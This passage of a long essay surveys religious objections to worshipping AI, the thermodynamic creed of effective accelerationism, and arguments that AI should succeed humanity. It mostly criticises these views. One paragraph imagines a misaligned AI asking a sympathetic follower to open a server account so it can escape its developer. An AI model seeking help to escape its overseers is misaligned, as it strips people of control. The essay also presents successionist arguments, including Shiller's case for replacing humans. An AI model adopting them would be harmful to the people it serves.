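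Sikh authorities object to AI-generated depictions of the Gurus, the religion's ten founding teachers, as they have long objected to actors playing them. They worry that the Gurus will be misrepresented. Sikhs hold that the last human Guru passed his authority to the scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, in 1708. A realistic video of a Guru saying something new would attribute invented words to a teacher whose authority now rests in a fixed text.

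### Robot monks and preachers

The charge of idolatry starts from the premise that people owe all their worship to a creator God. Buddhism has no such God, which may be part of why its temples have been more willing to experiment. Since 2019 the Kodai-ji temple in Kyoto has had a robot, Mindar, that delivers a sermon on a famous scripture. It takes the form of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. Székely adds two cases from 2026: Buddharoid, a robot monk introduced in Japan in February, and Gabi, a robot that Buddhists in Seoul ordained ahead of their spring festival.

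A Buddhist can still doubt that Gabi is really a monk. In early Buddhist texts, an act has moral weight because of the intention behind it, and a monk's vows are promises to train himself in a certain way. A robot with no intentions could recite the vows without promising anything. Someone might hold this doubt and still see no harm in the ceremony. Having a robot monk also does not imply obedience to AI. Visitors who bow to Mindar can be honouring Kannon, as they would in front of a wooden statue.

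Many Hindus worship before images made by craftsmen, so they cannot reject a machine merely because people made it. Priests perform a rite that invites the deity to be present in the image, and worshippers honour the deity there. On this understanding, a data centre would not deserve worship for being powerful or clever. Engineers in India have built robotic arms that wave lamps before a statue of the god Ganesha, a ritual normally performed by a person. Here the machine takes the worshipper's place, and the doubt is whether it can offer devotion.

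Székely describes a 2023 service at a Lutheran church in Fürth, Bavaria, for which AI systems produced the sermon, prayers, blessing and music. Avatars on a screen led the 37-minute service. The organisers wanted to see how a congregation would react, and kept human involvement to a minimum. The prayers were addressed to God, so the congregation was not worshipping ChatGPT, but it did let a machine choose the words and give the blessing. *Image and Artifact* would reject this, because its articles deny that a machine can pray or that the text it generates is preaching.

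### Replies from outside and inside religion

The charge of idolatry assumes that people owe God worship, which someone who does not believe in God has no reason to accept. If he wants AI to replace humanity, he will want to hear secular objections instead. But rejecting that premise does not show that AI deserves worship, and most atheists think nothing does. The argument still has force for the large majority of the world's people who belong to a religion, many of them in traditions that condemn idols.

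A more awkward reply for these religions is that believers already accept man-made objects and human intermediaries. Catholics kiss relics and pray before statues, Sikhs bow to a printed book, and many people let a priest or a mufti tell them what God requires. Religions that reject AI would then have to explain why a chatbot is worse.

Catholic and Orthodox Christians follow the Second Council of Nicaea, which taught in 787 that the honour people pay to an image passes to the person it depicts, so a woman who kisses an icon of Mary is honouring Mary. Levandowski's Godhead depicted nobody, so worshippers would have been honouring the machine itself. However, the council's reasoning would seem to permit a talking statue of a saint, as long as everyone understood what it was. Many Protestants avoid this problem by rejecting sacred images altogether.

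Religious traditions can say that a priest, as a go-between with God, is answerable in ways that software is not. His bishop can discipline him, his parishioners can see how he lives, and he expects God to judge him. That is a reasonable ground for trusting him more, though bishops have sometimes failed badly at the discipline, but it is not enough for the believer. Being created cannot disqualify a go-between, because priests and printed scriptures are created too. Believers who accept them do so because they believe God has authorised them.

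A believer might claim that God speaks through an AI, without claiming that the AI is God. The ban on idols does not exclude this, since in the Bible God speaks from a burning bush and gives a donkey the power of speech. A monotheist would have to reply that revelation is closed. Muslims hold that Muhammad was the last prophet, Catholics that public revelation ended with the apostles, and Sikhs that the scripture is now their Guru. Deuteronomy also requires people to reject a prophet who leads them to other gods, even if his signs come true, and this would cover an AI that did the same with an impressive record of predictions. These doctrines seem better suited than the ban on idols to stopping someone from taking a chatbot as a prophet. They would be weaker in churches that expect new prophecies, where members might judge an AI's messages one by one.

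Refusing to worship AI also doesn't settle whether it has moral status, since people can think it wrong to beat a dog without worshipping it. *Image and Artifact* tries to settle the question by denying that any degree of complexity, or any law, could give a machine personhood. The Southern Baptists ground human worth in a status that God gave people rather than in their abilities, so an AI would not gain that worth even if it outperformed everyone at everything. A believer who holds this view doesn't share one of the premises that led the programmer to open his account, but could still think it wrong to be cruel to a machine that suffered.

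Technology companies appear to care what churches conclude about this. Mint, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican unsuccessfully to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, responded that he disliked seeing people treat AI models as religious authorities or give up their own judgement to them, and that he considered this a safety problem. His motives may have been mixed, since he was distancing his company from a competitor, but he and the Vatican agree on this point.

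### How far the teaching restrains anyone

Nobody seems to have tested whether the idolatry argument makes people less likely to become devoted to an AI. A test would compare people who had heard the argument with similar people who had not. Existing surveys measure how Christians use AI and what they think of it, but these are only distantly related to worship.

Christian Today's *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* reports research suggesting that ordinary believers are less wary of AI than their clergy. The research is by Barna, a polling firm that studies American Christianity. The figures for pastors come from an online survey of 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, and those for practising Christians come from separate findings.

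| Use of AI | Pastors who felt positive | Practising Christians who felt positive |
|---|---|---|
| Writing sermons | 27% | 58% |
| Interpreting Scripture | 29% | 58% |
| Spiritual counselling | 10% | 47% |

The gap is widest for counselling, where people are most likely to take an answer as guidance for their lives. Respondents can feel positive about the idea and still be far from obeying a chatbot, and some may have pictured little more than a list of Bible verses.

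Pastors may also not have passed on any caution they feel. In the same survey, 94% said that churches should offer some guidance on AI, but 79% said that their own church had neither a written policy nor informal guidelines. Christianity Daily's *44% of Practicing Christians Use AI* reports that only about 12% of pastors felt equipped to guide people on AI, while nearly half of practising Christians would trust it to support their spiritual growth. The ERLC, the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, says it published a statement of principles with more than 70 signatories as early as 2019, but official statements can't restrain many people if nobody explains them in church.

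Many congregations avoid AI, but rarely for theological reasons. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) describes a survey of more than 7,400 American congregational leaders. Of the roughly 6,000 who answered the question, about two in three said their congregation did not use generative AI, and most of those said the subject had never come up. Among the smaller group who explained their position in their own words, theological objections were the least common reason for avoiding it, far behind environmental and ethical ones. Congregation size was the best predictor of use. Of congregations with 50 or fewer worshippers, 79% used no generative AI, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. Small churches may use it less because they have less routine writing to do, such as newsletters.

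These numbers seem to conflict with Barna's, in which only 13% of pastors did not use AI at all. But a pastor can use ChatGPT privately while his congregation does not use it, and Barna's respondents had all agreed to take a survey online. Lacey cites a Lifeway Research survey from September 2025 in which 42% of 1,003 Protestant pastors used or experimented with AI in ministry.

Believers also take religious questions directly to chatbots. Lacey quotes a report's finding that people send ChatGPT more than 70 million messages about religion a week, including nearly 22 million about studying sacred texts and 16 million about religious practices and holy days. If those two categories don't overlap, they make up just over half of the total, and many of those messages are probably questions people used to look up in a book. The totals count messages rather than people, and they don't measure how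 many senders followed the answers they got.

There is better evidence that people find machines unconvincing as preachers. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared people who heard a robot preach at a Buddhist temple with people who heard a human. They then randomly assigned worshippers at a Taoist temple to hear one or the other. At both temples, people who heard the robot found the preacher less credible and showed less religious commitment. An online experiment gave similar results. The researchers' explanation is that people believe preachers who seem to have minds and who visibly live by what they teach, for example by giving up money or marriage, which a robot cannot do.

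Neither Buddhists nor Taoists have a doctrine against idols like the Vatican's, so the distrust in those temples must have had another source. That distrust may be fading, since the temple robots only gave set sermons, while people can now talk with a chatbot for months about a problem such as a divorce. And if thoughts of God make people more open to an AI's advice, as experiments by Karataş and Cutright suggest, a sermon on human weakness could in principle do the same.

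Some preachers do give this warning in their sermons. Higgins describes Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and linked it to the end times. Members had been asking him about AI, and he said they were more anxious about it than about anything else in his roughly 50 years of preaching. But he also hopes AI will find cures for diseases, and thinks America should not slow down and let China get ahead. His sermon might make parishioners less likely to trust a machine that claimed divine authority, but it gives them no reason to want AI developed more slowly.

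The ban on worshipping other gods is probably most effective against open worship of an AI. It is so central to Judaism, Christianity and Islam that a practising member who prayed to a chatbot would know she was breaking with her religion. The ban is likely to do much less to stop her from regularly asking a chatbot what to do, because she could do that for years without ever thinking of it as a god.

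## The thermodynamic creed of effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, base their case for developing AI as fast as possible on their interpretation of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They have had far more influence than any AI church, and several well-known investors have adopted the label.

A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. According to RealClearBooks' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), several people replied asking what e/acc was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". That July, Jezos and another pseudonymous user, bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the main statement of the doctrine.

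In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked at Google and founded a chip company, Extropic. Verdon told Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, that anyone who wants to create an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. On the podcast Manifold in 2026, he said he had built Jezos as an "instrumental character" with extreme opinions because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, and the notes and his long interviews are better ones.

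The tweets contain the most religious language. Verdon has called e/acc "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult". In a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wrote that his side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Much of this is probably a joke, but the notes, which are serious, also include a call for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and a reference to a "will of the universe".

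### The argument step by step

The notes are a list of short claims, and some are hard to follow. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. Life arose through "dissipative adaptation". Matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, which helps it to last and to make copies of itself.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
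3. Evolution is a special case of this, because more copies use up free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It helps living things find resources, and past a certain scale it becomes conscious.
5. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which sends resources wherever they help civilisation to grow.
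6. No central authority can understand such a system well enough to steer it, and regulation removes the variety that lets it adapt.
7. Minds don't have to be biological, and most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so growth will eventually need minds that run on something else.
8. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the whole process up.

Free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the energy in a tank of petrol. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy and matter have spread out. After a drive, the petrol's energy still exists, but it has spread into warm air and exhaust and can't move the car again. Physicists call this loss dissipation.

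The creed depends mostly on the claim that the universe favours futures with more dissipation. Without that claim, evolution, intelligence and capitalism might still be real and useful, but nobody could recommend them on the grounds that the universe favours them.

### What Crooks and England showed

The notes credit this claim to the physicist Jeremy England and to what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". The part that matters here is a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. When someone pours milk into coffee, the milk spreads out. The laws governing single molecules work equally well in both directions, so the milk could in principle gather itself up again. The Crooks fluctuation theorem puts a number on how unlikely that is:

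P(forward, +σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = exp(σ)

Here σ is the total entropy that a process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. In words, a process that produces a given amount of entropy is exponentially more likely than a run of the reverse process that removes the same amount. If σ is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. For a small system that gives off heat to its surroundings, a related formula connects two exact arrangements of its molecules, i and j:

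P(i→j) / P(j→i) = exp(Q/kT)

Q is the heat the system releases in going from i to j, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.

Both formulas compare a process with its own reverse. Verdon and bayeslord need to compare two different futures, a and b, that start from the same place. That takes one more line of algebra, in which the second formula for a is divided by the same formula for b:

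P(i→a) / P(i→b) = [P(a→i) / P(b→i)] × exp[(Qa − Qb)/kT]

The last factor grows exponentially with the extra heat that a releases, which is the strongest support for "exponentially favors". But the factor in square brackets can easily outweigh it. Suppose Qa exceeds Qb by five times kT, which favours a by a factor of about 148. If the way back from a is 1,000 times less likely than the way back from b, b is still about seven times as likely as a. A paperback would release far more heat by burning than by yellowing on a shelf, but most paperbacks yellow because burning needs something to start it.

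England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied this kind of reasoning to things that copy themselves. He imagined a single bacterium in a nutrient broth, which soon becomes two. The reverse, in which one of the two falls apart into exactly the food that went into it, is possible but absurdly unlikely. Let g be the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. The chance of going from one replicator to two in a short time is then proportional to g, and the chance of going back is proportional to δ. The version that England (2013) published in a journal is a bound on the ratio of these rates:

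Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

Q is now the average heat released in making one copy, ΔS is the change in entropy inside the system, and ln is the natural logarithm. The faster something copies itself and the longer its copies last, the more entropy it has to produce each time.

England used the example of an RNA molecule that copies itself in a test tube. It doubles in one hour and has a half-life of four years, or about 35,000 hours, so the ratio of its growth rate to its decay rate, g/δ, is about 35,000. The logarithm of that ratio is about 10.5. Multiplying it by the thermal energy of a mole of molecules, a little over 0.6 kilocalories, gives a minimum energy release of between 6 and 7 kilocalories per mole, which England reports as 7. (He assumed that the change in internal entropy was negligible.) Experiments suggest the reaction actually releases about 10, so the molecule wastes little energy.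 DNA has a much longer half-life, about 30 million years, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release at least 16. The reaction can't supply that much, so DNA could not copy itself this quickly by this route.

### What the bound leaves open

England's result sets a minimum on the entropy produced in making copies that do not easily break down. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that this minimum falls to zero when growth and decay are equal. The result does not imply that a system is more likely to exist if it produces more entropy than the minimum. An electric heater, for example, produces plenty of entropy but does not make copies of itself.

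England's own examples, if anything, show how little heat replicators can release. He calculated that an *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times the minimum heat when it divides, and found it remarkable that releasing half as much would bring it close to the physical limit. A replicator that releases more heat can grow faster, because it can have a larger ratio of g to δ. But it may use the heat for something else or waste it. The bound also has no term for intelligence, and his examples, RNA and *E. coli*, have practically none.

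Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, disputes even this modest reading. He extended the bound from one replicator to a population of n and found that the minimum entropy production rises with ln n. For a large enough population, it would exceed any finite amount, which makes no sense for a fixed chemical reaction. He concluded that no replicator can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at constant rates per head. Real replicators can decay into waste products at a constant rate, but then copying and decay are separate processes, and no universal law connects their speeds.

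The RNA example seems vulnerable to this objection. The four-year half-life is for hydrolysis, in which water cuts the strand, but the exact reverse of copying would take up the small phosphate group that copying released. The 7-kilocalorie figure is a safe minimum only if that reverse reaction is no faster than hydrolysis. Kolchinsky accepts the general method, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's underlying relation without assuming that the molecules move randomly. The dispute is over how far the relation applies to living things, and e/acc needs it to apply to everything from bacteria to stock markets.

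England later developed the more speculative idea of dissipative adaptation. He proposed that matter under a steady push from an outside energy source can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy. This process might help explain how life began. The hypothesis is about what some systems do under suitable conditions, and it does not rank all possible futures.

Another of England's points is hard to reconcile with the idea that the universe has a will. He observed that physics alone doesn't distinguish a bacterium from the sugar it eats, since both are just moving particles. Somebody has to decide which arrangements count as a bacterium before anyone can count copies. One could equally use the same physics to track the number of sugar molecules, which falls as the bacteria multiply, and nothing in the equations makes one count more important than the other.

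### From likely to good

Even if physics had supported Verdon and bayeslord's claim that futures with more dissipation are more probable, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring those futures about. A reader made this point in the comments under the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her body to feed younger living things. Everything the doctor tells her family about the nitrogen cycle may be true, but they aren't making a mistake about biology when they still want her treated.

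Verdon has since tried to fill the gap. He told Manifold that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that capturing free energy is a better measure of a civilisation's progress. He prefers the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. He argues that pleasure and pain evolved as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so people would do better to aim at survival directly than to pursue pleasure.

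But the reason people came to have a desire is often different from what they desire. Humans probably like sweet things because sugar provided calories when they were scarce, and someone who enjoys a sugar-free drink hasn't failed at anything. Parents may love their children because such love helped genes to spread, but they love the children themselves. Explaining where pain came from doesn't show that it matters only as a warning.

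Verdon doesn't seem to apply his own measure consistently either. When Hsu asked him for a nightmare scenario, he described a world government that uses a single powerful AI to control everyone. He said he would rather die than let that happen, and that it would be "no way to live". He also expects such a society to stagnate and use less energy than a free one, and he may be right. But if it used more, it would rank higher on the Kardashev scale, and Verdon would presumably still object. His reason would have to be that he cares about freedom, which isn't in the equations.

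In the interview, Verdon also appeals to self-interest. His slogan is "accelerate or die", meaning that people and countries that hold back will lose out to those that press on. This is often true of companies, and it is a serious problem for any government that wants to slow AI down alone. But it is a much weaker reason for everybody to go faster, because winning the race does not protect the winner if the danger is that humans lose control of the technology.

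It is also unclear why a process driven by physics needs supporters. Verdon said that people don't have the power to stop progress, but he also warned that regulators might stop it. He could answer that physics sets the direction and people affect the speed, which is roughly what the notes suggest in describing efforts to help the process along. But then slowing down would break no law of nature. A commenter under *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, made the related complaint that regulators and altruists are part of nature too, and that e/acc has never explained why thermodynamics would produce them.

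### Markets, minds and humans

The best argument in the notes does not depend on thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord argue that central planners work with crude models, get their information late and make errors that spread through the whole system. Economists have long defended markets on similar grounds. The argument is a good reason not to let a ministry choose which start-ups to fund, but it is less persuasive against rules for products that could kill bystanders if each seller were free to experiment.

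They defend variety by citing the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Hsu suggested to Verdon that we keep as much variety as possible while cutting the small chance of a disaster for humans. Verdon answered that this is impossible, because rare disasters and rare breakthroughs come from the same willingness to take risks. Aviation suggests otherwise, since regulators helped make flying far safer while engineers went on designing new aircraft. Selection also works by removing failures from a large population. When a start-up fails, thousands of others carry on, but there is only one humanity, so a fatal experiment would leave nothing for selection to improve.

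The notes give even less support for the step from intelligence to consciousness. They say that consciousness "is posited" as what happens when intelligence grows past a threshold, and that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because conscious minds would have a thermodynamic or evolutionary advantage. But selection can only act on what a system does. If a system without feelings could design the same power station as a conscious one, it would have no disadvantage, and the notes give no reason to think it couldn't design one. This matters a lot to anyone who hopes that machines will carry on something valuable, because a galaxy full of efficient machines might contain nobody who enjoys it. By Verdon's later measure this wouldn't count against the galaxy, since free energy is the same whether or not anyone feels anything.

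Verdon compares his critics to the people who attacked Galileo for denying that the Earth was at the centre. He thinks putting humans first is the same sort of error. But caring especially about humans, unlike geocentrism, is not a belief about the physical world. Astronomers who know the Earth isn't at the centre still worry about asteroids hitting it. Someone can also accept that a machine mind would be as valuable as a human one and still care whether one replaces the other. A father can think that all children matter equally and still refuse to swap his daughter for a cleverer girl. Some writers defend replacement by AI on ethical grounds that don't depend on physics, and this objection alone would not defeat their arguments.

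### What e/acc says about replacing humans

The notes state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and contrast this with transhumanism. They add that "parts of e/acc", such as Beff, consider themselves post-humanists, who think that intelligence will have to move to non-biological material to spread to the stars. The notes call it "overly restrictive" to stay attached to the human form forever. They don't call for killing or removing humans, but they also don't say what would happen to the humans who stayed behind, which is an odd omission in a document about the long-term future.

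In 2026 Verdon described several paths for people. Those who stay as they are would become less fit for a changing world and die out. Others could change their genes quickly, perhaps with help from AI, or merge with machines. There would also be purely synthetic minds with no connection to humans. He thinks all of these will happen and said he was "at peace with all these paths happening". At other moments he sounded friendlier to humans, saying he wanted a "symbiotic" relationship with machines and praising the human brain for running on 20 watts. He advised people who believe in biology to work on improving it.

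That makes him a successionist in a weak sense at most. He accepts that unmodified humans may fade away and doesn't seem to consider it a great loss, but he doesn't campaign for it. Hsu went further than his guest, saying that if "some ape-like thing" were still in charge in the far future, something would have gone very badly wrong.

Many people who used the "e/acc" label never subscribed to the thermodynamic creed. *Tech Strikes Back* quotes an anonymous supporter who advised people to build something hard, whether a family, a start-up or a spaceship, and to "just build". Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told Studio Dirt that the most committed people tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. Somebody who wants cheaper energy and fewer permits can put "e/acc" in a Twitter profile without having read anything about non-biological minds, so the label is weak evidence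 of whether that person would welcome a future without humans.

### Land and Andreessen

The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence came from the English philosopher Nick Land, who is credited in a footnote to the notes. *The no-human future*, an Aeon essay by Vincent Lê (2026), is the most detailed recent account of him. Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. After a breakdown late in the decade he moved to Shanghai, and later became a leading figure on the "neo-reactionary" right, which rejects democracy. The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" in 2010 for Land's strand of theory. White supremacists who hope to start a race war also use the word, but they are unconnected to e/acc.

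In Lê's reading, Land has always wanted to undermine human self-importance. As a young man he thought a revolution against capitalism would do it. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better, because it was on the way to producing a superintelligence that would make human thought look limited and accidental. Land's *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* describes a process that grows only to grow. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes, calling the process "inherently nihilistic".

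Verdon and bayeslord kept Land's idea that capital and machines drive their own growth, but dropped his nihilism. Land thought this growth had no purpose beyond itself, whereas they treated it as a guide to what people should want. Land's version is bleaker, but it doesn't infer that the outcome is good because it is likely, since he never claims that it will be good for anyone. Breland, in *merchants of death*, reported that e/acc's supporters distanced themselves from Land, who holds far-right views. By 2026 Verdon was willing to tell Manifold "I'm Landian", though only in the sense that he considers capitalism literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

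Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped create the first widely used web browser, brought the movement to a much larger audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. He named Jezos among his "patron saints" and, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, listed Land as well. Yet the manifesto contradicts Land on the main point. Andreessen wrote that the machinery of technology and capital "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "works for us". In Land's account, humans work for it, and only for a while. Lê thinks the optimists have misunderstood Land, though they may also have taken only the parts they liked.

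Andreessen is the clearest case of a prominent ally who wants acceleration for the sake of people. In his manifesto, he predicts that more technology will solve every material problem, including poverty and climate change. That could be wildly optimistic, but it can be tested against evidence about human lives. If AI made most people poorer or caused a large number of deaths, Andreessen would have to admit that his prediction had failed, while someone who followed only the Kardashev scale could still call the result progress.

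### The movement by 2026

E/acc's supporters got much of what they wanted from politics. Several of the movement's allies in the technology industry backed Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Lê presents the Stargate Project, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure and research by 2029, as Trump's way of returning the favour. It's hard to say how much the philosophy contributed, because the companies had commercial reasons to want the same thing. Verdon told Manifold "we won", then added "at least for now" and wondered whether opinion was swinging back.

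Enthusiasm for the movement seems to have faded. The LessWrong post describes e/acc as "for the most part, dead" and says hardly anyone mentions it on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. Its explanation is that believing in AI no longer made anyone special once everybody used it, and that the products were often mediocre. A commenter thought that a movement that demanded an unregulated industry would naturally fade after getting one. These are the impressions of two people on a forum where many readers disliked e/acc from the start. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) also finds few accelerationists left, but it is mostly about people who hoped technology would lead beyond capitalism, which e/acc never hoped for.

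Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an episode of the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen's investment firm. Buterin defends a rival position, d/acc, which calls for more careful acceleration that avoids concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon has also said that he is working with researchers from the school of the neuroscientist Karl Friston on papers that would set out his framework more formally, which could fix some of the problems with its physics. He admits that he has a financial interest in the result, because Extropic is developing computers that it describes in the same thermodynamic terms.

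A follower who accepted the whole creed could find reasons in it to help a misaligned AI. He already thinks that central control does harm, that silicon is as good as flesh, and that whatever spreads fastest deserves to spread. If a system asked him to open a server account so it could escape its developer, he might see the developer as one more regulator. But Verdon wants many competing AI systems and open-source models that anyone can run, and an AI that took control of everything would be very close to the world government he fears. His followers would therefore have more reason to publish a model for everyone than to help one system win. They would have difficulty telling which they were doing, since an AI that meant to dominate the others could easily describe itself as just another competitor.

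## The argument that AI should succeed humanity

Successionism does not depend on e/acc's claims about physics. The more careful successionists argue from ethics or from how parents feel about their children, and some are among the most respected people in AI.

### Four claims in one

Successionists tend to slide between four claims:

1. AI will succeed humanity.
2. Letting it do so is permissible.
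3. The result would be better than humanity surviving.
4. People should work to bring it about.

Someone who approves of AI succeeding humanity may think it permissible, better, or both. For example, a person may believe that AIs would lead better lives than people do and still think it wrong to push anyone aside for them. Similarly, a surgeon can agree that five survivors are better than one and still refuse to kill a healthy visitor whose organs would save five patients.

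"Succession" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI takes over the important decisions while people go on living, perhaps in great comfort, or that no people are left. An argument that people should give up power to AI doesn't by itself show that they should die out.

### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, set out his view in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part version:

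1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. The second outcome might horrify some people, but humanity would not have lost control to machines.

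Patel was generous to accept all four steps. The lack of a world government isn't enough to make a technology unstoppable. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did. AI is a much harder case, because those chemicals had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage.

The step from intelligence to power is as doubtful here as in Way of the Future's creed. Chess programs have outplayed everyone for about twenty years without gaining power, because they have no aims beyond the game and no way to act outside it. Sutton could answer that, with nobody in overall charge, someone will build systems with broader aims and the means to pursue them. That seems plausible, and AI agents already act on the internet. But then the argument depends on what people choose to build, so it is odd to call the result inevitable. The argument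 also includes no date, and even an inevitable outcome can be worth delaying, as death is when doctors treat their patients.

In *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and argued that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". His remarks to Patel undercut this, because he granted that succession could turn out well or badly, and people would need to know which to expect before they felt proud of it. Sutton also told Patel that attitudes to change depend on how satisfied people are with the present, which he considers "pretty bad". Patel answered with the example of Russians in the 1900s who were fed up with the tsar. They had good reason to want change, but also to ask what sort of change they would get before supporting it.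 Dissatisfaction can justify taking a risk only if the change has a decent chance of improving things.

Sutton also argues that most people never had much control anyway, over atomic bombs or their own governments. Daniel Faggella interviewed him in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, part of a podcast series on what should come after humanity. The title is an exaggeration. A citizen with one vote among a hundred million has almost no control over her government, but she would still lose something if somebody abolished elections.

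Sutton also finds it aggressive to insist that the future go one's own way, since doing so leads to conflict. By that standard, though, a company that builds a superintelligence is far more aggressive than the people who ask it to wait. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary. If he means this strictly, it would block most routes to succession, because a great many people would refuse.

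He sees the universe as passing through four stages: dust, stars, planets that give rise to life, and now designed entities. He thinks design is an advance because we will understand the minds we design, whereas parents produce children without understanding how intelligence works. This describes current AI poorly, because developers train their systems and then try to find out what the systems have learned, as the researchers did with the agent that ignored the coin.

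Sutton suggests that we can appreciate the transition by stepping aside from being human and taking "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase for the ethical idea that one person's good matters no more than another's. He did not think this idea favoured extinction, and wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

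### What extinction would take away

Whether replacement could be better than survival depends on what is bad about extinction. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted the answers into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. On further-loss views, it is also bad because it prevents everything that would have come afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, though nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

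The table applies these views to three endings, including the one that successionists hope for, in which happy AIs remain.

| View | People stop having children and leave no AIs | People stop having children and leave happy AIs | An AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if everyone chose it freely | Not bad, if everyone chose it freely | Very bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Depends on what counts as a loss | Very bad |
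| Pro-extinctionist | Better than continuing | Depends on why humans should go | A terrible event with a better aftermath |

Most successionists seem to be further-loss thinkers who believe that AIs could make up for the loss. Further-loss thinkers hold that human extinction would be bad partly because of what would be lost beyond the harm to those who die. It is easiest to believe that AIs could replace this if the loss is future happiness, whose value might not depend on who has it, and harder if the loss includes human friendships, family jokes and the memory of the dead. Pro-extinctionists who want humanity to end because they think life is mostly suffering have no reason to fill the galaxy with new minds that might suffer too, so they are less natural allies of successionists than they seem.

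The word "human" causes further confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Under that definition, an AI could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes wrote "hx-risk" for threats to humans specifically and "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent extinction but disagree about whether our species has to survive.

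### The argument from impartial value

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. The 2024 essay *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes the exchange from Business Insider. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, adds the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. These accounts are weak evidence of what Page thinks now because they rely on other people's memories of an argument at a party.

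Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. If a machine could suffer, it would be hard to explain why its suffering mattered less because it was made of silicon. But this supports giving machines equal consideration, not replacing humanity with them. People who campaign against factory farming, for example, don't want animals to replace humans. The argument for replacement also requires the idea that we should make the future contain as much good as possible, whoever enjoys it.

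Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, developed that idea in the journal Bioethics. His argument has five premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant feature that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. We could leave out human faults such as cruelty and ageing, so their lives would be much better than ours.
3. Land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial creatures could get more wellbeing out of them.
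4. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings would then come to exist.
5. Replacing ourselves could have a comparatively low cost.

Shiller concludes that once we can make such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction. He rules out force and suicide, and he would not bar anyone from having a child. He imagines humanity dying out gradually, with artificial progeny to keep the last humans company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the decent thing to do.

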